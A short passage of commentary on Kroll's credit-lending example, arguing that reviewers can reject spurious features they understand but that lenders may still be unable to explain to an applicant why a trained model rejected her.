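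In Kroll's credit example, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are more likely to repay. Kroll would have reviewers reject such a model, however strong the correlation, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily borrow a suit. That is sensible, but reviewers can judge this only because they already understand clothes. For a feature that no one understands, they would have to rely on records of what the developers tried and why.

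Those records can include reasons for the choices people made, such as which data to collect and what to predict, but not for each weight, because training set the weights and nobody chose them. Kroll is right that this doesn't excuse the lender, which did choose to use the model. But a company can fully explain its own decisions and still be unable to tell an applicant, in terms she could dispute, why the model rejected her application.
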